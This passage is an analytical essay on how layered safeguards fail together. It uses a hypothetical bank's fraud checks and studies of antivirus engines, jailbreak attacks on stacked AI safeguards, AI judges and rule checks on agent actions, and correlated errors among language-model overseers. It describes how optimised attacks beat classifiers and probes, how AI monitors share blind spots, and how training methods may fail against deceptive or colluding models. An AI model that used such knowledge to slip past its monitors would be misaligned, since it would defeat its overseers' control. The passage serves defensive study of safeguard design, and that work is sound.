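Multiplying the two miss rates underestimated the joint miss rate for 554 of the pairs (91%), and the true rate for those pairs was 6.1 times higher on average. The error was more than tenfold for 58 pairs and reached a factor of 87. The effect was most striking among nine firewalls tested in 2013. If their misses had been independent, no exploit should have got past more than three of them, but eight got past all nine.

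Pairs with very low predicted rates can have very large ratios, which may inflate the average of 6.1. When Frei averaged the joint miss rates within each group of products before comparing them with the prediction, the prediction was off by a factor of 1.3 to 5.8, depending on the group. The table compares the groups with the smallest and largest errors.

| Group | Average miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | Ratio | Approximate φ |
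|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus, 2012 | 45.4% | 20.5% | 26.0% | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| Firewalls, 2013 | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% | 5.8 | 0.19 |

The last column is calculated as if every product in a group had the group's average miss rate. On that assumption, the correlation was about the same in both groups, but it made the prediction far less accurate for firewalls because each one missed so little.

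According to Frei, the overlap arises because most vendors rely on the same sources of information about threats. A second product still helped, reducing the average miss rate for firewalls and intrusion prevention systems from 5.8% with one device to 0.8% with two. In effect, the second device missed about 14% of what the first had let through, more than twice its usual rate.

Antivirus researchers in London reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different method. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) analysed malware detection by several products, and *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) extended the analysis. Decoy computers had collected 1,599 malware samples in 2008. The researchers used the results of submitting each sample to 32 antivirus engines every day for up to 30 days.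 They then dropped the six worst engines to avoid exaggerating the benefit of adding another.

No single engine caught every sample, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs did, as did just over half of all groups of three. No sample evaded more than 14 engines on the same day, so any 15 of the 26 would have caught them all. The engines also differed in how long they took to recognise new malware, so a computer running several was at risk only until the fastest vendor responded.

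Two engines that each missed 0.3% of the submissions would be expected to have less than one joint miss if they failed independently. Finding no joint misses for such a pair is therefore weak evidence about φ and doesn't show that the engines failed independently. The service that ran the engines also helped their vendors catch up by passing the samples on to them, which a criminal wouldn't do.

The study also shows how repeated attempts can inflate a sample. Each engine received up to 47,970 submissions. Under the rule of three, a perfect score on that many independent tests would give an upper limit of about 0.006%. But these were the same 1,599 samples submitted repeatedly. Counting each sample once raises the limit to about 0.19%, almost the same as the bank's claim. Even that may be too low, because some malware rewrites itself each time it spreads, so several samples could be copies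 of one program.

Both studies measured same-attempt failure, since every product faced the same file or exploit. They combined the products only on paper, and nobody designed the attacks to beat a particular pair. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues observed in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that there was little evidence of any kind about using several different safeguards in computer security.

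### Combining test results with fraud records

A successful red-team attack proves that the bank's checks can fail together. A failed attack is weaker evidence that they can't, because a real criminal may have more time or better software. Criminals may also bribe an employee or use stolen records, which the bank can't ask its testers to do. But the testers may know how the checks work, and they don't have to worry about arrest. Without other evidence, the bank can't tell whether its test was harder or easier than real fraud.

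A test can't show how many criminals are as well equipped as the testers, either. The bank chose how many attempts to assign to each skill level, so the overall joint miss rate in the test partly reflects its own choice. What the test can provide is a joint miss rate for each kind of attacker, and the fraud records can then help to estimate how common each kind is:

joint miss rate = sum of (share of attacks from each kind of attacker × joint miss rate for that kind)

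Suppose the testers reproduce the earlier mixture. The voice check misses 90% of equipped impostors and 12.2% of others, and the four checks together miss 66% of equipped impostors and about 0.01% of others. The bank's records, corrected as far as possible for undiscovered fraud, show that the voice check misses 20% of real attacks. If w is the equipped share, then:

0.90w + 0.122(1 − w) = 0.20

This gives a w of about 10% and a joint miss rate of 6.6%. The records won't be exact, so the bank should calculate a range. If the equipped share is between 5% and 15%, the joint miss rate is between about 3% and 10%.

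The bank can then check whether the test resembles real fraud. If w is 10%, the test results predict that the face check will miss 41% of the criminals who beat the voice check. If the bank's records of real attacks show only 20%, the criminals who can clone a voice are probably worse at copying faces than the testers were, and the 6.6% is too high for now. If the records show 60%, either the testers were too weak or the criminals know something the testers didn't, and the bank should find out why the rate is higher before it relies on either figure.

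The bank should sometimes trust the test over its fraud records, because the records can't include an attack that criminals haven't started using. A testing team can try a new voice generator the week it comes out. If the generator gets past the checks, the bank can calculate what would happen if criminals adopted it.

The bank should keep a description of the attack with every result, including the software versions, the testers' budget and the date. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that a measure of how differently safeguards fail means little unless it is reported with the attacker and target used to produce it. For example, a joint miss rate measured with last year's voice clones may not apply to criminals who use newer ones.

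## Measurements on the safeguards around AI models

Researchers can measure joint failure more directly in the safeguards around AI models than in a bank's checks, because they can repeat a test thousands of times without involving customers or risking money.

Developers usually protect a language model with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. They may also add classifiers, which block requests and replies that break the rules. They may add probes, which look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity. If the model is an agent that can run commands or change files, fixed rules or other AI models can check each action before it takes effect.

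As at the bank, an attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, so the same question about independence arises.

Two studies from 2026 measured this overlap directly. One used optimised attacks, which software had revised many times to get past a particular safeguard, and the other used unoptimised harmful actions.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Vicuna, the main target, refuses less readily than Llama. For each of 100 harmful requests, software optimised an attack against each safeguard separately, and the researchers ran the experiment three times. They then repeated it with a different optimised attack. An AI model graded most of the replies.

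The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Vicuna, and how many of 100 harmless requests went unanswered.

| Safeguard | How it works | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own refusal training | 74% | 22% | 8 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds very improbable | 72% | 24% | 8 |
| Anomaly check | Blocks text with unusual surface features, without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8 |
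| Guard model | A separate model judges the request and the reply | 3% | 19% | 26 |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activity midway through the model | 73% | 21% | 26 |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activity near the model's input | 75% | 21% | 15 |
| Refusal reminder | A standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39 |
| Altered-copies vote | Runs several slightly changed copies of the request and goes with the majority | 65% | 19% | 20 |

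Only the guard model made a large difference against the first attack, and five of the other six safeguards had no measurable effect. The middle-layer probe had blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original form, but it blocked none of the optimised versions.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then tested whether the attack beat different safeguards on the same requests. For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because repeated runs of the same attack with no safeguard in place agreed with one another at an average φ of 0.62. Five pairs exceeded this baseline, but by at most 0.026, which is within the range of the baseline's three estimates (0.56 to 0.66).

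Two safeguards that did nothing would also reach this baseline. Each would seem to stop 26% of attacks, because the model's own refusal training stops that share by itself. If the two sets of results were independent, both safeguards would fail on about 55% of requests. With a φ of 0.62, both fail on about 67%.

The pairs that included the guard model had a φ between 0.01 and 0.11, but the guard model missed too few attacks for these low values to mean much.

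Comparing only requests that were about equally easy to get answered without a safeguard lowered the average φ for the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so the difficulty of the requests explained 71% of the association. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, φ fell from 0.285 to 0.187, and difficulty explained only 34%. Differences in difficulty, the cause that Eckhardt and Lee identified, therefore account for much of the overlap, at least on the weaker model.

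Joint failures are a problem for the developer whatever causes them, but the cause affects what might help. If two safeguards fail together because certain requests are easy to get answered, replacing one safeguard with a similar one from another supplier probably won't help much, but better refusal training might.

All these figures measure shared vulnerability, because the software prepared attacks separately for each safeguard. To measure same-attempt failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 optimised prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1, because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the model's own reply. This perfect correlation is therefore not evidence that their methods do or don't share a weakness. Two other safeguards changed the outcome for only a few prompts.

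A safeguard can also block many attacks without preventing much harm. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway. Harmful outcomes were therefore almost as common as with no safeguard.

### All the layers at once

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked complete sets of safeguards. On Vicuna, six layers without the guard model let through 57% of attacks. The prediction from separate tests was 47%, the share of requests on which the attack had beaten every one of the six layers. On Llama-2, the six layers let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a prediction of 1.3%.

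The best of the six safeguards let through 65% on its own. Based on the separate tests, adding the other five should have reduced that by about 17 percentage points, but the reduction was only 7. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than its stronger member alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions among the safeguards, but luck probably accounts for much of it. An attack on the complete set has to succeed only once, while a request counts toward the prediction only if separate attacks on each safeguard succeeded. Two safeguards that do nothing would produce a predicted attack success rate of 67% and a real one of 74%, a gap similar to the 7 to 9 points for the four real pairs. Whatever the cause, testing the safeguards separately made them look more effective than they were.

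The results for harmless requests are clearer evidence of interaction, because nobody optimised those requests. Based on the separate tests, the full set of seven safeguards should have refused 60 of 100, but it refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change how the model produces its reply, and together they seem to cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the full set refused 398.

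These refusal rates would probably be lower for ordinary users, because the 100 harmless requests were written as counterparts to the harmful ones. But the full set is still a poor trade-off. The guard model alone refused 26 harmless requests and let through 3% of the first attack. The full set let through 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even the guard model looks less dependable against the second attack, which succeeded 19% of the time against it and 22% of the time with no safeguard. Attacks on each safeguard received extra search time, however, which may hide some of the guard model's benefit. Greater effort can't explain why the second attack beat the guard model more often than the first did, because it typically tried 24 versions of each request, compared with 720 for the first. The refusal reminder had no measurable effect on the first attack but cut the second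 attack's success rate to 7%. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have kept the guard model and dropped the reminder.

The finding about pairs held up better. Under the second attack, only one of the 15 pairs without the guard model exceeded the baseline, by 0.03. The grading is a bigger worry, since the AI grader was inconsistent and a human reviewer, one of the two researchers, often disagreed with it. With the reviewer's labels used where available, no pair exceeded the baseline. But the study covers only small, old models, and Alotaibi and Ahmed don't claim the results apply to the most capable ones.

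### Rules and AI judges on agents' actions

Yang studied the checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One check used 174 rules to search the text of the action for known patterns. The others were AI judges, chat models that read the action and give a verdict. The four main judges were three Claude models and one model recorded as GPT-5.5.

Every check judged the same 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Nobody had optimised the actions to get past the checks, so the results apply to ordinary dangerous actions, not to those a determined attacker would choose.

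Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rule layer missed slightly more than either judge, at 13.4%, but it and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independence. Pairing that judge with the rule layer instead of the other judge therefore reduced joint misses by about three quarters.

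Measured in multiplication-equivalent layers, any two judges equaled 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, while the rule layer and one judge equaled 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together equaled about 1.65, less than the rule layer with any one of them. Using another supplier's judge made little difference. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with the other judges on two of the three collections of actions, the pairs equaled 1.3 to 1.4.

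A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which cut the layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the extended rules caught nothing that both the original rules and a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, but it caught a few that groups of three judges had let through.

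### Why Yang did not establish independence

The rule layer's main weakness was actions in areas its rules weren't written for. It missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in the collection that covered cloud services and other such areas, but only about 6% in each of the other two. Those lower rates make the rule layer look better than it is, because the developers had tuned the rules on one of the two collections and had added a missing rule after an action in the other revealed the gap.

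Even if such a check fails independently of its partner, it still lets through about half of what its partner misses. The count of multiplication-equivalent layers doesn't show this.

Combining the collections may also have hidden some correlation. Across all 560 dangerous actions, the typical φ between the rule layer and a judge was close to zero, but it was about 0.09 within the second collection, about 0.10 within the third, and slightly negative within the first. These correlations are small and could be due to chance, but they are a reason to treat the combined figure with caution.

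Yang tested whether the data could support a claim of independence. To pass the main test, a miss by one check had to change the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four rule-and-judge pairs passed, mostly because there were too few joint misses to tell. All four met a looser standard, a φ below 0.30, but Yang rejected that standard because two judges whose errors clearly overlapped also met it. Yang concluded that the study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, which is weaker than showing that none exists.

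Results were less favourable on a collection of risky commands from another research team. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The rule-and-judge pairs fell about halfway between independence and complete overlap, while pairs of judges were still much closer to complete overlap. Differences in difficulty among the commands accounted for most of the overlap between the rules and the judges.

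Two details of the experiment would also matter to a bank. The GPT-5.5 judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as stops and 9.8% if they counted as misses, and switching between the two counts reversed five of Yang's conclusions. Yang also found that the provider had answered 50 of 112 batches for one judge with a different model version from the one requested. Most of those changes showed up only in the record of which version had replied, so a customer who doesn't keep that record could unknowingly combine results from two model versions.

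### Why the two studies differ

Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't distinguish any pair's overlap from the baseline, while Yang found a large difference between kinds of pairs. The studies seem to disagree partly because Alotaibi and Ahmed's main figures measure shared vulnerability, while Yang's measure failure on the same attempt.

Yang points out that the correlations between judges resemble the φ values of 0.30 to 0.75 in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's work. In that version they had also attacked each safeguard separately, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

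The baselines differ too. Alotaibi and Ahmed had to separate each safeguard's effect from the refusals of the model behind it. Yang's checks judged actions directly, so every miss was a failure of the check itself. Yang still had to account for difficulty, which explained between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on how the study measured it.

Whether safeguards fail together may depend most on the attacker. Yang's rule layer and the judges missed different actions when nobody was trying to beat both. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, and then try to fool the judge.

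Yang's results support, up to a point, combining safeguards that use different methods. But Alotaibi and Ahmed's anomaly check had no measurable effect on the success of either attack on Vicuna, even though it used no model and was as different from the other safeguards as Yang's rules were from the judges. This fits Littlewood and colleagues' warning against choosing a method just because it is different.

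### Shared errors across language models

Yang's judges overlapped even when they came from different companies, and larger studies have found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers that 71 models on one leaderboard gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

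Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even across companies and designs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each model only with those from other developers and correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

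Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. An AI model that supervises another may therefore be most likely to approve the errors it would make itself.

These two studies used models that are now old, but newer ones show the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On a general test, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation (φ) between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a safety dataset, their average accuracy was only 71%, and φ was 0.60.

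The errors of weaker open models were much less correlated with those of the leading models, with an average φ of 0.07 on the general test. A mixed panel of 11 judges therefore contained more independent information than six leading models alone. But as with the rule layer, independence is less useful when it comes with a high error rate. On the general test, a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, by 71% to 68%.

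Studies of voting panels often convert the average φ into a number of independent votes. They divide the number of judges by the correction used earlier for repeated attempts by one group of fraudsters, with φ in place of r. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families and found an average φ of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6. The average φ was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so changing families lowered φ more than changing the prompt did, but the judges were still far from independent.

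The number of effective votes is a measure for panels that decide by majority. For checks in series, where one catch is enough, it matters more how often every judge is wrong at once. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed.

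The studies differ widely on how much of the overlap comes from difficult cases. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve on the main dataset. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation between leading models on the general test. By contrast, difficulty explained 71% of the association in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment.

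This is probably because each study measured "difficulty" differently. Kohli measured how much people disagreed, and Hossain and colleagues measured how often weaker models were wrong. Neither measure necessarily identifies the questions that are hard for strong models. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often attacks succeeded against the model that the safeguards were protecting, which is much closer to what they were trying to explain.

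### Training methods with the same weaknesses

The same concern applies to the methods developers use to make a model safe in the first place. Dung and Mai examined seven of these methods against seven conditions under which they might fail. They reasoned about each combination from the literature, ran no experiments, and call the result exploratory.

Three of the methods fit easily into how companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings, based on written principles. Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.

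The other four depart further from that. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal patterns that are associated with traits such as dishonesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for AI helpers, and the combined result trains the next model.

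The table follows Dung and Mai's own. "Yes" means that they think the method could fail under that condition.

| Method | Safety costs too much | Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Model deceives early in training | AI systems collude | Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Judging work is as hard as doing it | Good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
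| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

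RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. These three methods are also the easiest to adopt, so a company that combines them for convenience may get much less protection than it would expect from the number of methods. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, which is that good behaviour can fail to carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining these two but don't know whether they would work together.

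Some entries in Dung and Mai's table are debatable, and some conflict with their own text. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both. The table also marks a jump in abilities as unclear for Scientist AI, but in the text they describe it as a weakness. Changing the table to match the text would make both methods look less attractive.

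Calculating φ would require the probability of each condition and the chance that a method fails when that condition occurs, and this table gives neither. Two methods that share one weakness could fail together more often than two that share five, if that one weakness causes failures more often. The analysis is more useful for choosing which combinations to test.

### What carries over to identity checks

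A customer who is easy to imitate is the closest parallel to a request that is easy to get answered. If the bank finds that its voice and face checks fail for the same customers, it should compare customers with similar amounts of speech, video and personal information online. If the correlation mostly disappears within those groups, the overlap comes from what attackers can find out about customers, and changing the supplier of one check is unlikely to help much.

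The results for AI judges suggest that a second deepfake detector, even from a rival company, may share errors with the first, just as language models do. A rule that holds any large payment to a new recipient uses different evidence from the detectors, so it resembles Yang's rule layer. It may catch frauds that both detectors miss, but it would miss a thief who takes small amounts or pays an existing recipient.

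The bank also needs to test the whole sequence on real customers. If each of its four checks wrongly refuses 3% of them, the bank might expect to refuse at most 12%, which would happen if no customer failed more than one check. That limit holds only if the checks don't affect one another. A customer who has just struggled with the face check may answer questions badly or type differently than usual, and the bank could then refuse people whom every check would have accepted on its own.

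The φ values can't be applied directly to the bank's checks. The AI safeguards all dealt with the same text or a model's response to it, while an impostor has to prepare something different for each of the bank's checks. That could make the bank's checks overlap less than two AI judges do. But if the impostor's tools produce everything from the same public material, the overlap could be as large or larger.

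## What an adapting attacker does to an estimate

Red-team tests and fraud records both describe past attacks. One objection to analyses such as Dung and Mai's comparison of AI safety methods is that, if the adversary is intelligent, it doesn't matter how often safeguards normally fail together. An intelligent adversary can search for an attack that every check misses, making safeguards fail together even if they would almost never do so by chance.

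The objection rules out treating a past correlation as a fixed property of the checks. Alotaibi and Ahmed agree that such an estimate "moves when the opponent does", and report that one filter stopped one kind of attack completely but did nothing against another. Yang warns that the near-zero correlation between rules and AI judges does not protect against an attacker who aims for the actions that both miss.

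Some combinations of checks can still be harder to defeat than others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests, in which the institute's experts found weaknesses in the safeguards of every AI system they examined. But for some kinds of harmful request, the effort they needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much work the developers had put into them. The tests compared whole systems, so they don't show how much of the difference came from layering.

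In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) measure a defence by the effort an attacker needs to defeat it. Their example is a motor controlled through three encrypted channels, where an attacker needs the keys to two channels to send false commands. Suppose the attacker has tried 1% of the possible keys on every channel. If all three channels use the same key, the attacker has a 1% chance of having found it. If each channel has its own random key, the chance of having found at least two is only 0.03%. A patient attacker will eventually break either system, but one with limited resources is much less likely to break the second. Separate keys are little help if the encryption has a serious flaw.

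*The solution to alignment is many not one*, a 2023 essay on AI safety, concedes that a powerful AI might break every defence at once, but argues that the AI wouldn't know exactly which defences it faced. It may not stay ignorant, because attackers learn from failed attempts. Gashi and colleagues assume that an attacker may even buy a copy of the system to study.

The bank can also set a limit that doesn't depend on φ. Littlewood and Strigini accept that attackers control the mix of attacks, and recommend measuring safeguards separately against each kind. In the earlier example, some impostors had a voice clone and others had stolen records. The questions missed 10% of those with a clone, and the voice check missed 2% of those with records. At most 10% of impostors can therefore beat both checks, whatever the mix and however strongly the misses overlap. The limit fails when a new kind of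 attacker appears, such as an impostor with both a clone and the records.

### When more impostors are equipped

In the bank's mixture, 10% of impostors are equipped, and each check misses 90% of them. The table shows what happens if the equipped share rises while each check's miss rate against each group stays the same.

| Equipped share | Joint miss rate predicted by multiplication | Actual joint miss rate | φ for voice and face |
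|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 6.6% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 7.8% | 32.8% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 46.6% | 59.0% | 0.42 |
| 100% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 0 |

At 50%, the four checks separately miss 51%, 46%, 62% and 54% of impostors. A bank that updated all four figures and then multiplied them would still underestimate the joint miss rate by a factor of four.

φ rises at first because the bank faces a more even mix of two very different groups. It falls once nearly all the impostors are equipped, because they are then much alike. At 90%, φ is lower than it was at 10%, but nine times as large a share of attacks succeeds.

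Alotaibi and Ahmed advise treating an estimate from a weaker adversary as an upper limit on how differently the safeguards fail. The bank's case complicates this advice, because stronger attackers can make the checks there look more independent. It also isn't always obvious which adversary is weaker, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model did worse against the attack that used far fewer prompts.

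The number of blocked attacks can also be misleading. If the bank faces 10,000 attacks a year and the equipped share rises from 10% to 50%, blocked attacks fall from 9,343 to 6,719 while successful ones rise from 657 to 3,281. A manager who sees only the blocked attacks may conclude that fraud is declining.

But a higher joint miss rate doesn't always mean more theft. Suppose the bank starts with 100 equipped impostors and 900 others, and 800 of the others give up because they almost never succeed. Half of those who remain are equipped, so the joint miss rate rises to 32.8%, but about 66 impostors succeed, the same number as before.

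### Lohn's model of very many attackers

AI could also increase the number of attacks. Worms and botnets mostly repeat the same attack, so a target that withstands one attempt usually withstands them all. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers AI agents creative enough to make every attempt different. The model assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, that the defences fail independently, and that each defence has the same probability p of failing. With n defences and N attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

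L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

When L is small, it is roughly N × pⁿ, so doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk, and each new defence multiplies it by p. In one of Lohn's examples, five attackers face ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time, and the chance of a breach is about 0.1%. By the same formula, the risk would stay at that level against five million attackers if there were 27 such defences, or if each of the original ten failed only about 11% of the time. Lohn therefore concludes that modest improvements in the number or quality of defences can offset an enormous increase in attacks.

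Giving every defence the same failure rate is a cautious simplification. The bank's checks miss 23.75% of impostors on average. Four independent checks that each missed this share would let through 0.32% of impostors, compared with 0.2% using their actual rates. The assumption that the defences are independent matters much more.

Suppose the number of attackers rises tenfold and the bank wants to keep the number of successful attacks the same. If its checks failed independently, it could do this by adding two more like the existing ones. But if 10% of the impostors are equipped and beat each new check 90% of the time, it would need to add 22 instead of two. Adding checks doesn't help at all against a cause that defeats every check. If 1 attempt in 1,000 involves such a cause, then 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success.

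In the 2019 paper, Lohn found that similarity among attackers favours the defender, because a defence that stops one will often stop others like it. If thousands of criminals use the same voice generator, a detector that learns to recognise it could protect the bank from all of them. The bank would lose that advantage against AI agents that were truly independent of each other.

### Attackers that learn from failure

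In another version of Lohn's model, attackers learn, so a defence that an attacker has broken stays broken for that attacker until the defender notices and repairs it.

If the bank's four checks fail independently and an impostor starts over each time, the first success takes 500 attempts on average. An impostor who can keep what worked and improve only what failed would get past all four checks after about 18 failures on average.

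The bank's best protection is then to notice failed attempts. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the impostor permanently blocked, about 46% of these impostors eventually succeed. If the chance is 50%, only 1.4% do. If the bank always blocks the impostor after one failure, the figure returns to 0.2%.

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. Lohn calculates that the chance of even one breach is below 5%, and that doubling any one of the number of defences, their difficulty or the detection rate would reduce it to about one in a hundred million.

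Those figures are too optimistic, because the formula uses the average number of attempts and some attackers will be luckier than average. If every attempt is about as likely to break the defence as to expose the attacker, an attacker has roughly an even chance of getting past each defence unnoticed. About 1 in 33,000 attackers would get past all 15, so 100,000 attackers would produce about three breaches on average, with around a 95% chance of at least one. Six more defences would bring that chance back below 5%. Lohn's general conclusion therefore still holds, provided that the defences don't share a cause of failure.

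### One strong check or several weak ones

If several weak checks share a weakness, one excellent check may be a better use of the money. OscarD (2025) argues in the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that a sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. For example, ordinary firewalls and antivirus software won't stop government hackers who know of flaws that the software's makers haven't found.

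Suppose the imaginary bank could replace its four checks with a single one that misses 2% of impostors, whether or not they are equipped. Multiplying the four checks' miss rates gives 0.2%, which makes them look ten times better than the single check. But in the mixture, they let through 6.6% of impostors, more than three times as many as the single check. The four weaker checks are better only if fewer than about 3% of impostors are equipped.

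The single check has no backup, so if someone finds a way to defeat it completely, every impostor who uses that method gets in. If someone completely defeats the voice check in the four-check system and nothing else changes, the joint miss rate rises only from 6.6% to 7.4%. OscarD acknowledges that even thoroughly checked software may have an unknown flaw.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) treats the choice between one safeguard and several as a budget problem. In its model, if everything worth stealing is in one place, the defender should spend the whole budget on a single perimeter, positioned to make the attacker's cheapest route as expensive as possible. In another example, with a web application and a sensitive database, the best plan splits the budget equally between two points.

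Weak layers can still help by delaying attackers, alerting the defender or raising the cost of an attack. The bank's four checks together stop 34% of equipped impostors, and each failure gives staff a chance to notice the attack. If the bank limits transfers to $1,000, an equipped impostor can expect about $656 per attempt, so the attack is worthwhile if preparing it costs less than that. A weak check that adds $10 to the cost will deter few criminals, but one that adds several hundred dollars might deter more.

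Another commenter on OscarD's post, writing from a safety engineering perspective, objects that defence in depth means adding a second barrier because even a very good one can fail, and was never meant to justify weaker barriers. OscarD replies that a limited budget still forces a choice between a few strong layers and many weak ones. For the bank, the better choice depends on how each option performs against equipped impostors.

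### When an estimate expires

As with its test results, the bank should date its overall estimate and state which attackers the estimate assumes. For example, it might report that in November 2026, with 10% of impostors equipped, its joint miss rate was 6.6%.

The bank should put a worst case beside that average. If every impostor were equipped, the joint miss rate would be about 66%, or as much as 90% if the checks' misses among equipped impostors overlapped completely. Suppose the bank expects 1,000 attacks a year and limits each theft to $5,000. It would lose about $330,000 at the average rate and $3.3 million at the 66% rate. The bank could set aside reserves for the smaller loss and choose a transfer limit that would let it survive the larger one. Even the worst case covers only the kinds of attack that the bank has tested.

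Estimates can go out of date even if nobody changes the checks. Gashi and colleagues point out that the longer an encryption method is in use, the more likely someone is to find a weakness. The bank should therefore set a date for the next full test, and test sooner if voice or face generators improve noticeably.

A first test of a new generator can be small. In the mixture, ordinary impostors beat the voice check about 12% of the time. Suppose testers with ordinary skills try ten clones from a new consumer program. If the true rate were still 12%, they would get five or more successes less than 1% of the time. If the program has made them as effective as equipped impostors, they will almost always get at least five. Five or more successes would therefore justify a full test of all four checks, though they wouldn't give the bank a new joint miss rate.

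A publicly reported bypass of safeguards is another reason to test them again. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The institute shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems. After a fix, an estimate made before the attack no longer describes the current system.

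Until the bank has tested a repaired check, it should assume that the check misses every attack. The 7.4% joint miss rate calculated for a defeated voice check holds only if the other three checks perform as before. If the method that beat the voice check also produces convincing faces and answers, many ordinary impostors could become equipped at the same time. If half of all impostors were equipped and the voice check stopped nobody, the joint miss rate would be about 36%.

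## Changes that lower joint failure, and what they cost

The imaginary bank's four checks have a joint miss rate of 6.6%, and the bank is considering a fifth. Several vendors offer products that miss 10% of impostors when tested alone. If the new check judges resemblance, as the bank's other checks do, it might miss 90% of equipped impostors and about 1% of the rest. If its misses are unrelated to an impostor's skill at imitation, it will miss 10% of each group.

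| Fifth check | Miss rate on its own | Miss rate against equipped impostors | Joint miss rate of all five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 6.6% |
| Judges resemblance | 10% | 90% | 5.9% |
| Unrelated to imitation | 10% | 10% | 0.66% |
| Unrelated to imitation, but weak | 80% | 80% | 5.3% |

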